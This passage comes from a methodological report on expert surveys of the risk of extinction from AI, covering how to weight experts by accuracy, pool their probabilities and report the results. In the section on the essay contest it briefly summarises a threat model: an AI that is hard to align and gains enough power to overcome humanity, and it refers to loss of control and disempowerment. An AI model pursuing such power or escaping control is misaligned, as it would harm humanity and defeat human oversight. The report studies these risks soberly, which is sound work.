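People can easily drop these details when they repeat results. The Delphi report itself states that forecasters in the XPT gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that figure was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth as high.

The table can't show whether deliberation raises or lowers estimates, because the event, the deadline and the people differ between studies. To find out, AI Impacts could invite a random half of its respondents to a structured panel and email the same question to the other half. Some people would refuse the longer task, so the organisers would have to compare everyone invited to the panel with everyone sent the email, or recruit only people willing to do either before splitting them into groups.

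### What the disagreement implies

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities can't disagree once their current probabilities are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that real people rarely meet these conditions, and the assumption of shared starting probabilities is especially doubtful. Sceptics and worried experts continue to disagree, so either they began with different assumptions, at least one side reasons badly, or both.

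If a general outlook produces most of the gap between the two groups, each group's number is weaker evidence for an outsider, because the concerned group might have said about 20%, and the sceptics about 0.1%, across a wide range of true risks. Agreement within a group also adds little evidence, because members' opinions partly depend on one another. Both groups said that their own views would be strongly affected if their peers changed their minds by 2030.

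It would be a mistake to treat the lower number as the safe default. A sceptic who says 0.12% can't think there is more than a 0.6% chance that 20% is the right figure, since 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. That is a lot of confidence to have in one side of an unresolved argument. An outsider who thinks that the sceptics are right with 90% probability, and the concerned group otherwise, arrives at

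0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

This is about 17 times the sceptics' own estimate.

The sceptics can fairly reply that the organisers chose the concerned group because its estimates were high, so the group's existence is no evidence that those estimates are right. If an outsider gave every alarming estimate a tenth of the weight, anyone could raise the outsider's overall estimate by naming a larger number. The outsider therefore needs some reason to take the concerned group seriously, such as its knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, which gives little reason to dismiss either.

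Experts and superforecasters agree more on priorities than on probabilities. When the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the follow-up, one sceptic wrote that even a 1% risk is high. A government may not need to know which group is right to decide whether to fund more research on AI risk, but it would need to know before deciding whether to halt AI development.

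## Weighting experts by their measured accuracy

Experts and superforecasters in the XPT gave very different probabilities of extinction, and a policy decision can depend on which group's forecasts are used. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts about pandemics to ask whether speeding up science would do more good than harm. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Faster science can look harmful on the experts' forecasts, but on the superforecasters' it looks harmful only to someone who places an enormous value on the far future.

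One way to avoid picking a side is to test people and give more weight to those who do well. Superforecaster status is already a crude weight of this kind. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, point out that choosing superforecasters effectively gives zero weight to 98% of the participants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting project. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a finer method in the late 1980s and named it the classical model.

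### How the classical model works

The analyst starts with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon know. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that ask for forecasts in the experts' own field whose outcomes will soon be known. An analyst who wants to know how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could ask for the figures for recent years a month before they are officially published. Questions that only test memory are no use, because the aim is to measure how well experts judge their own uncertainty.

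Experts answer each question with three numbers, their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first number, a 50% chance of falling below the second, and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The three numbers create four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score compares these percentages with what happened. If there are N seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

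T = 2N × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. All ten true answers fall between Ana's 5% and 95% quantiles, five on each side of her medians, so her pattern is 0, 5, 5, 0. Ben's pattern is 3, 2, 2, 3.

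Ana: T = 20 × (1.0 × ln(0.5/0.45)) ≈ 2.1, which gives a score of 0.55

Ben: T = 20 × (0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45)) ≈ 15.0, which gives a score of 0.0018

| True answers in each interval | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 (Ana) | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (Ben) | 6 | 0.0018 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

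Ana falls slightly short of the best possible score because a 90% range should miss about one answer in ten, and hers missed none. Ben's ranges are far too narrow. The expert in the last row never missed, but every true answer was below this expert's median, so the guesses are consistently too high.

An expert could earn a good calibration score with very wide ranges that tell nobody anything. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, extends it by 10% at each end, and calculates

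information = the sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p/r)

where r is the fraction of the whole span that an interval takes up. If the span runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. If Ana averages 0.55 for information and Ben 1.14, their products are about 0.30 and 0.002. Ana gets 99.3% of the weight and Ben 0.7%, even though his ranges are half as wide as hers. As Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, calibration affects the weights much more than information does because it varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information usually varies by less than a factor of three.

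Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The theory requires a cut-off so that, in the long run, experts can expect their best score only by stating what they believe, but it doesn't determine the cut-off's value. Analysts often choose the value that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the seed questions. Cooke notes that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

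Ten questions are a weak basis for these weights because they can reveal only large differences in skill. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except for four medians, and whose calibration scores were 0.83 and 0.39. They warn against treating the first as clearly better and recommend at least 15 seed questions. The formula would still give the first expert about twice the weight of the second.

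### Do the weights beat an equal vote?

Experts' scores differ enough to make testing worthwhile. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi looked at 530 experts in 49 studies and found that about three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report that in an earlier set of 33 studies, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

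Luck alone can't explain these differences. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues also estimate, however, that in about a fifth of the studies the experts may not have differed in any lasting way.

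On the seed questions, accuracy-weighted combinations almost always do better than equally weighted ones. They had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, and in 53 of the 58 that Cooke later listed. But this is a weak test. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that it judges the weights with the same formula and questions used to set them.

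The decision theorist Robert Clemen had raised the second problem earlier, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen 2008), where he asked how the weights perform on questions that were not used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The weighted combination did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that two equally good methods would produce fairly often by chance.

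In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's results and confirmed them, but argued that the test is biased. Removing a question lowers the weight of experts who answered it well and raises the weight of those who answered it badly, so the weights always shift toward the experts who do worse on the question being predicted. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they start with equal weight. Removing one tails result makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, and lowers the combined probability of tails on that toss from 50% to 32%.

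Later tests set the weights on one group of seed questions and tried them on another.

| Test | Weighted combination won | Chance of this many wins or more if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 9 of 14 studies | 21% |
| Cooke, questions split in half | 20 of 26 comparisons | 0.5% |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every possible split | 45 of 62 studies | Under 0.1% |
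| Colson and Cooke, weights set on 80% of questions | 26 of 33 studies | Under 0.1% |
| Cooke and colleagues, same method | 42 of 49 studies | Under 0.0001% |

The last row includes the 33 studies from the row above. Cooke took part in most of the work, and other researchers got weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke doubt that the software in those tests was reliable.

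Even in the favourable results, the weighted combinations were less well calibrated on new questions than equal weights, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. They scored better overall because they were much more informative. Someone who worries more about false confidence than about vagueness could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Comparing best guesses with the true values tests the weighting without relying on Cooke's scores. Justin Eggstaff and his colleagues found the weighted median closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million test predictions. But much of the gain over a plain average of the experts' medians comes from asking for ranges. That average typically had an error 1.65 times as large as the weighted combination's and 1.46 times as large as that of an equal-weight combination of the experts' full distributions. In a study for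 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. Their medians averaged 533, while both combinations of their full distributions had medians close to the correct answer of 200.

### Ice sheets and unstable weights

In a 2013 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels. As with extinction by AI, people have to decide what to do before they know the answer. Ten experts answered 11 seed questions, and only two of the experts received any weight in the optimised combination.

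On the seed questions, the weighted combination had a combined score of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted combination scored 0.88 times as high as the equally weighted one. Weighting therefore did not help on the held-out questions in this study, and the case for it rests on its average performance across studies.

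A second ice-sheet study in 2018 used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Its weighted combination scored far better on the seed questions than equal weighting did, at 0.88 against 0.07. Cooke and colleagues then recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it. They accept that such tests validate the method but not any particular set of weights.

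### Would it work for extinction by AI?

ESPAI didn't score its respondents' accuracy, so its organisers had no basis for weighting their answers by it. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to large groups to quantify uncertainty, and they want such surveys to be sharply distinguished from structured expert judgement.

Some of ESPAI's questions have a suitable format, since the years respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI are quantiles. Once enough milestones have arrived, an analyst could check which intervals they fell in. But scoring only those milestones would favour people who expected fast progress, and each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions.

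Respondents answer the extinction questions with a single probability. Hanea and Nane insist that seed questions must have exactly the same format as the questions that matter, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Cooke proposed a version of his model for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and few people have used it.

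Turning the extinction question into one about quantiles wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a survey asked how many people AI will have killed by 2100. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 3% and one who puts it at 0.03% could give the same three quantiles, because both place extinction above the 95th percentile. Cooke deliberately chose an information score that is insensitive to the extremes, where expert judgements are poorly constrained. That is sensible for most engineering problems, but for anyone who puts the risk below 5%, extinction falls in the part of the distribution that the method barely tests.

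The subject of the seed questions also matters, because questions about AI benchmarks would test only the technical side of the judgement. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set when a study covers several fields. For AI risk, this could include questions about benchmark scores, the time companies take to fix security flaws and the speed of past responses to epidemics. Nobody would know whether skill on these questions extends to extinction. In the XPT, short-run accuracy barely correlated with views on risk. If that holds more widely, weighting by accuracy would, on average, leave the combined estimate unchanged and make it depend on fewer people.

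Forecasts on benchmark questions also tend to be right or wrong together, since one surprise in the pace of AI can upset all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can then get a terrible score for missing a single shared surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test using Cooke's score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. If the correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of them can be equivalent to more than about 15 independent ones. Twenty benchmark questions from the same two years might therefore test little more than a few independent predictions about the speed of progress.

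These weaknesses would matter a great deal because the weights are so uneven. Suppose Ana puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and Ben at 20%. Equal weights give an average of about 10%, but weights based on their answers to ten seed questions about other subjects give about 0.2%. If they swapped their views on extinction and kept their scores, the weighted average would be almost 20%, nearly a hundred times higher.

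Cooke's list of 58 studies from 2006 to 2021 covers subjects from ice sheets to tobacco and obesity, but none of the titles mentions AI. Two studies on politics are probably the closest in subject. Weighting experts by accuracy did much better than weighting them equally in the one labelled "GeoPol" (0.49 against 0.11), but worse in the one on political violence (0.23 against 0.46), even though it was scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

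### Scoring people on how well they predict others

The XPT rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts where nobody could observe the actual outcomes in time. This method is called reciprocal scoring, and it measures a skill called intersubjective accuracy.

Rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers is less circular than it sounds, because it can give them a reason to study the evidence even though nobody can check the forecast itself for decades. If a participant believes the others are careful and well informed but doesn't know what they think, her best way to predict their answers is to judge where the evidence leads.

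In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from all causes at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

If intersubjective accuracy is a sign of good judgement, these results are a reason to trust the lower estimates. People who understand a debate well enough to predict others' views may also have weighed it more carefully. The estimates of the top fifths of the two groups differ by only 0.7 percentage points, whereas the medians for all experts and all superforecasters were 6% and 1%.

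But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose the group's true median estimate is 6%, and every expert predicts a median halfway between that and their own estimate. An expert who says 0% predicts 3% and is off by 3 points. One who says 32% predicts 19% and is off by 13 points. Both make the same mistake to the same degree, but the more worried expert looks far less accurate if errors are scored in percentage points, because an estimate can be at most 6 points below the median but up to 94 points above it. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's worry, which fits this explanation well.

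The score can also reward knowing what others think. If the true risk were 30% and nearly everyone said 1%, a participant would score best by predicting that they would say 1%, whether she had seen the danger or had only read what others wrote. She could still report 30% as her own forecast, so the method doesn't force dissenters to conform, but it can't distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. According to Clancy, XPT participants saw other groups' forecasts in the final stage, so high scores may partly reflect attention to those forecasts.

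It is therefore too early to treat the top fifth as a panel of the best judges. If the score favours people close to the consensus, selecting people by that score partly explains the small gap between the best experts and the best superforecasters. The institute regards intersubjective accuracy as a possible early indicator of reliable long-range forecasts and is still testing it. As the XPT's questions for 2030 and 2050 resolve, the institute can check whether the people who predicted others' forecasts well also predicted events well. If they did, reciprocal scores would have one advantage over seed questions about benchmarks, because they can test people on the extinction question itself.

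## Combining thousands of answers into one number

Even an analyst who gives every expert the same weight has to choose a formula for combining their answers. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. A third common formula, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 3.5%.

To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all five researchers and takes the fifth root:

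(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0358

Odds of 0.0358 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 3.5%. This method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so changing an answer from 0.01% to 0.1% affects the result about as much as changing it from 0.1% to 1%. Either change would barely affect the mean.

Some analysts then extremise the result, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1, which pushes it further from 50%. Multiplying by 2 squares the odds, so 3.5% becomes 0.13%.

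| Rule | The five answers | With 0% instead of 0.1% | With 90% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Same, extremised by a factor of 2 | 0.13% | 0% | 0.31% |

The highest and lowest results in the first column differ by a factor of about 100, though they come from the same five answers.

### What each rule assumes

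Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the mean is correct when exactly one of the answers applies and nobody knows which. If a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, one fatal in 2% of cases and the other in 40%, the chance of death is the mean, 21%. Using the mean for a survey assumes that each researcher has a different theory of what AI will do, that one of the theories is right, and that all are equally likely to be the right one.

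The mean is wrong when each person holds a separate piece of the evidence. In Kahn's example, the right combination of independent forecasts of 70% and 80% is 88%, but their mean is 75%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best combination in such cases, because no body of information would lead to it. They recommend extremising to make up for averaging's failure to combine the evidence.

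The geometric mean of odds doesn't add evidence together either. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, interprets it as the belief of a single expert who received evidence of average strength. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right when everyone reports the same evidence, because there is then no further evidence to add.

Extremising has a good record in forecasting tournaments, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) partly explains why. It proves that, for a method closely related to the log-odds average, a small shift towards the extremes is more likely to help than to hurt on any non-trivial problem.

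For extinction, it is unclear even whether extremising should raise or lower the pooled answer. Satopää and Ungar describe extremising as a move away from the "marginal mean", roughly the probability people would give before seeing any particular evidence. That may be near 50% for a typical tournament question, but few people would start at 50% for human extinction. If the five researchers started at 1%, a pooled answer of 3.5% means the evidence has, on balance, raised their estimates. Doubling the pooled answer's distance from 1% on the log-odds scale raises it to about 11%, while doubling its distance from 50% lowers it to 0.13%.

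The starting point matters even more if the researchers' evidence is fully independent. In that case the right answer is

combined odds = product of the five odds × (starting odds against)⁴

The last factor ensures that the starting odds, which each researcher's answer already includes, count only once. The combined probability is about 1 in 17 million if the researchers all started at 50%, 0.8% if they started at 5%, and 85% if they started at 1%. The 85% figure is so high because a researcher who moved from 1% to 50% must have seen very strong evidence. No survey records where AI researchers started, and their evidence overlaps heavily, so there is little reason to extremise the ESPAI answers in either direction.

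### Rules with different virtues

Another way to choose a rule is to list the properties it should have. One is that the probabilities it gives for mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to the probability it gives for any one of them happening. Suppose one researcher gives 1% to extinction and 9% to permanent disempowerment, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both put the chance of one or the other at 10%. The means are 5% for each outcome and 10% for the two together. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.1% for each outcome, or 6.1% in total, but 10% for the two together. Medians can fail in the same way, and those for ESPAI's five outcomes do.

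The mean passes this test because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave that event, not on how the analyst divides up the other possibilities. Tammet and colleagues cite proofs from 1980 and 1981 that, under certain conditions, weighted averages are the only pooling rules that both have this property and return the shared answer when everyone agrees.

The mean fails a different test, which is that the same news should lead to the same result whether the analyst applies it before or after combining the answers. Suppose all five researchers learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Updating each answer and then taking the mean gives 19.3%, but updating the original mean of 13.2% directly gives 23.4%. The geometric mean of odds passes, because doubling everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds. The median of five answers also passes.

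Tammet and colleagues point out that such results describe the rules but can't determine which one is correct, because that depends on how people arrived at their answers.

### Zeros and enormous spreads

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the mean is undefined. Answers to ESPAI's general extinction question ranged from 0% to 100%, so an analyst can't use this mean without changing some of the data.

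The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. If the lowest of the five researchers had said 0%, replacing it with 1% would give a pooled answer of 5.4%. Using 0.01% instead would give 2.2%, and using one in a million would give 0.9%.

The problem remains in large samples. If 10% of respondents typed 0%, counting their answers as one in a million instead of one in a thousand would roughly halve the pooled odds. If 20% did, the same change would cut the odds to about a quarter. The anonymised ESPAI answers are public, so anyone can calculate their geometric mean, but they would have to decide what a typed zero stands for. It could mean "impossible", "far below 1%" or "I don't take this question seriously".

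In the XPT, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the AI experts put the chance by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their estimates for 2030 spanned a factor of roughly ten billion. The disagreements within each group were far larger than the gap between the two groups' medians.

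Part of this spread may come from how people write tiny numbers. Someone who types 0.0000001% has probably not compared it with 0.00001%. Switching between the two would barely change the mean or the median, but the geometric mean reflects the full hundredfold difference. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero, which makes the group's geometric mean zero. Replacing their zeros with one in a quadrillion rather than one in a million would cut the group's pooled odds to about a quarter, and nobody knows which is closer to what the six believed.

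### Which number answers which question

The median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, though it isn't affected by how high the estimates in the upper half are.

Someone deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile needs the expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster times the harm it would do. If every respondent is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the harm times the mean estimate, 16.2%, by the same reasoning as for the patient with one of two diseases.

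The assumption of equal credibility matters a great deal, however. In the example with five researchers, one person contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 points. On ESPAI's question with five outcomes, about one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and they contributed at least 2.5 points to the mean of 9%. Careless answers distort the mean more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. If 1% of respondents type 100% when they mean zero, the mean rises by one point, but if they type zero when they mean 1%, it falls by only 0.01 points. A reader who thinks the most worried researchers are less reliable than the rest should use a lower figure than the mean, and one who thinks they have understood something the others have missed should use a higher one.

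The choice of rule doesn't always affect a decision. Tammet and colleagues found that even when rules give quite different results, those results often fall on the same side of 50%. For the five researchers, every rule in the table puts the probability of extinction well below 50%. But the choice would matter for a precaution worth taking only if the risk exceeds 10%, because the mean exceeds that threshold and the median does not.

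### How the rule changes the forecast for HLMI

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested several rules for combining answers to the 2023 ESPAI. He looked only at forecasts of when AI will match human workers, but answers about extinction are similarly lopsided. AI Impacts had fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, then taken the mean probability for each year.

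Taking the mean of the years instead would have produced nonsense. The median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years, so three such answers among some 390 respondents are enough to produce a mean close to 784,000.

Adamczewski took the median probability for each year. His combined curve starts lower than the one based on means and ends higher. For early years, most respondents give a low probability and a few give a high one, which pulls the mean up. For late years, the reverse happens. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a figure in the middle matches almost nobody's answer.

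Adamczewski also merged the questions about HLMI and full automation, which he regards as two wordings of the same question. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method, applied to HLMI alone, gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities. Merging the questions accounts for part of the difference. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether he combines probabilities or years.

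He could not use the geometric mean of odds directly, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were practically at 0% or 100%. He therefore tried winsorising, which replaces every answer beyond some limit with the limit itself. The geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean when he set the limits at 10% and 90%. Taking the ordinary mean of these forecasts was thus roughly equivalent to treating a 0.01% chance as a 10% chance. He considers that too extreme, because the survey had asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

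The same limits would make even less sense for extinction. On the general question, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%, so winsorising at 10% would raise all of those answers to 10% and erase most of the disagreement about whether the risk is small or negligible.

### Does wide uncertainty dissolve the risk?

In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that a mean can mislead when people multiply several numbers they are very uncertain about. They were trying to explain why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain ten billion other civilisations or none. The mean would be five billion, but seeing no sign of any would be unsurprising, because there was a 50% chance that none existed.

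An entrant in an essay contest on AI risk later used this idea to "dissolve" much of the danger. They started from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which six conditions must all hold for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. For instance, it must be hard to build AI that does what people want, and the AI must gain enough power to overcome humanity. The entrant asked 42 people from online communities interested in the subject for the probability of each condition, then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one person's answer at random for each condition and multiplied the six probabilities.

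The mean of the simulated risks was about 9.6%, but their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The entrant concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The results are so lopsided because a low probability in a chain lowers the final risk more than a high one can raise it. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% reduces the risk to 0.8%, but raising one to the maximum of 100% increases it only to 7.8%.

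This is a sound reason to expect many low results and a few high ones, but not to act as if the risk were 1.6%. A variant of a game proposed by one of the essay's readers shows why. You toss two coins and win only if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean of those chances is 25%, and their geometric mean of odds is about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you should play, because with a fresh pair of coins each time you would win a quarter of your games and gain $5 per game on average. Someone who trusted the 9% would expect to lose about $11 per game and refuse to play.

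If the steps are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, however widely the answers vary. Extra uncertainty therefore lowers the median and the geometric mean but doesn't change the mean.

It is doubtful that a person's answers about the six steps are independent of one another. Suppose one person gives every step 10%, for a total risk of one in a million, and another gives every step 99%, for a total of 94%. The mean of their totals is 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers at random, the mean drops to 2.6%, because most of the imaginary people it creates are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others. When the entrant kept each real person's answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to about 17% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The entrant considered this change too small to overturn the argument, but it nearly doubles the mean, which is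 the figure that matters for expected loss.

The form of the model may matter more than either problem. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity is safe if any one step fails. Other writers think several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If they are right, the same method would produce many simulations in which survival, rather than catastrophe, is unlikely. The entrant agreed that uncertainty about the model needed to be treated separately.

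The advice to look at the whole distribution still holds despite these objections. A player who could test the second coin before betting would gain a lot, and research that showed whether AI risk is high or low could be similarly valuable. ESPAI respondents estimate the total probability rather than the probability of separate steps, so there is no chain to simulate, but their answers are lopsided too. Someone who considers all respondents equally credible should think it slightly more likely than not that the right estimate is below 10%, but should still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 16.2%.

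### What a confidence interval measures

Survey results often come with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much a result might vary if the organisers drew another random sample of the same size. The standard deviation of the answers to ESPAI's general extinction question was 23 percentage points, so the interval for the mean is

16.2 ± 1.96 × 23/√1,321 ≈ 15.0% to 17.4%

The interval for the median runs from about the 47th to the 53rd percentile of the answers. The lower end is almost certainly 5%, and the upper end falls almost exactly where the 10% answers begin.

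Both intervals measure sampling error, not the range of possible risk. With four times as many respondents, both would be about half as wide in percentage points or percentiles, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. If every researcher in the world had answered, there would be no sampling error, but they could all still be wrong. The intervals also leave out error from the wording of the question or from people who didn't reply.

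Grace and colleagues warn against this misreading in a caption to their HLMI forecasts. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because they had come to agree. Adamczewski suspects that some casual readers missed the distinction. He says a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, and he prefers to show the middle half of respondents. That half's estimates of the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 run from 1% to 60%.

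The contrast is even greater in the XPT. Grace and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of less than eight, but the nonzero individual answers differ by a factor of up to 100 billion. For the 29 AI experts' median of 3%, the interval is 0.49% to 10%.

The spread of answers shows how much researchers disagree, but it isn't a direct measure of uncertainty about the risk. The middle half of the answers to ESPAI's general question covers 19 percentage points. If every researcher had said 5%, the spread would have been zero, but they might all have made the same mistake.

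## How policymakers should read the numbers

Most people see these surveys reported as a single number in a headline or speech, often with its meaning changed. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the 2023 ESPAI result as a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The 5% was the median answer from a group that disagreed widely, not a measurement of the risk. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and the version about losing control of AI had a median of 10%.

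Other errors make researchers look less worried than they are. Gizmodo also wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a non-zero chance. But 48% of them put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, so the share who gave a non-zero chance was probably higher. IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction", but the means were 16.2% for the general question and 14.4% for the version with a 100-year limit. A reader could also mistake 5% for the share of researchers who are worried, but 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

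Small differences in wording can change what a survey figure means. IFLScience quotes the survey team as writing that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw a "greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or disempowerment. Those figures include answers of exactly 10%, which so many researchers gave that the share who answered above 10% is much smaller.

Policymakers could accurately say that the median respondent in a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but that answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

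### What officials and legislators have made of the surveys

Official documents have mostly avoided quoting a probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites ESPAI in its section on loss of control, but only to show that experts disagree. It gives no probability there and describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also described the range of opinion in words. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate also describes the disagreement without quoting a probability.

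Describing the risk with a word like "modest" avoids false precision, but it leaves out information a government needs. One official could read "modest" as 0.1% and another as 10%, and they might support very different policies as a result. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science drew on desk research and more than 50 experts for a paper on advanced AI. The Journal (2023) reported that the paper described an existential threat as a risk that many experts think has "very low likelihood", but found too little evidence to rule it out. Readers can't tell from that phrase whether a researcher who says 5% agrees with those experts.

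Legislators have quoted numbers more readily. In January 2026, the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had seen at least a 10% chance of superintelligence causing an outcome as bad as extinction. The share was actually 48% on the question with five outcomes. The loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%, would have supported his claim better, though only 162 people answered it. More seriously, he did not mention that 25% of respondents to the five-outcome question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, as Grace reported.

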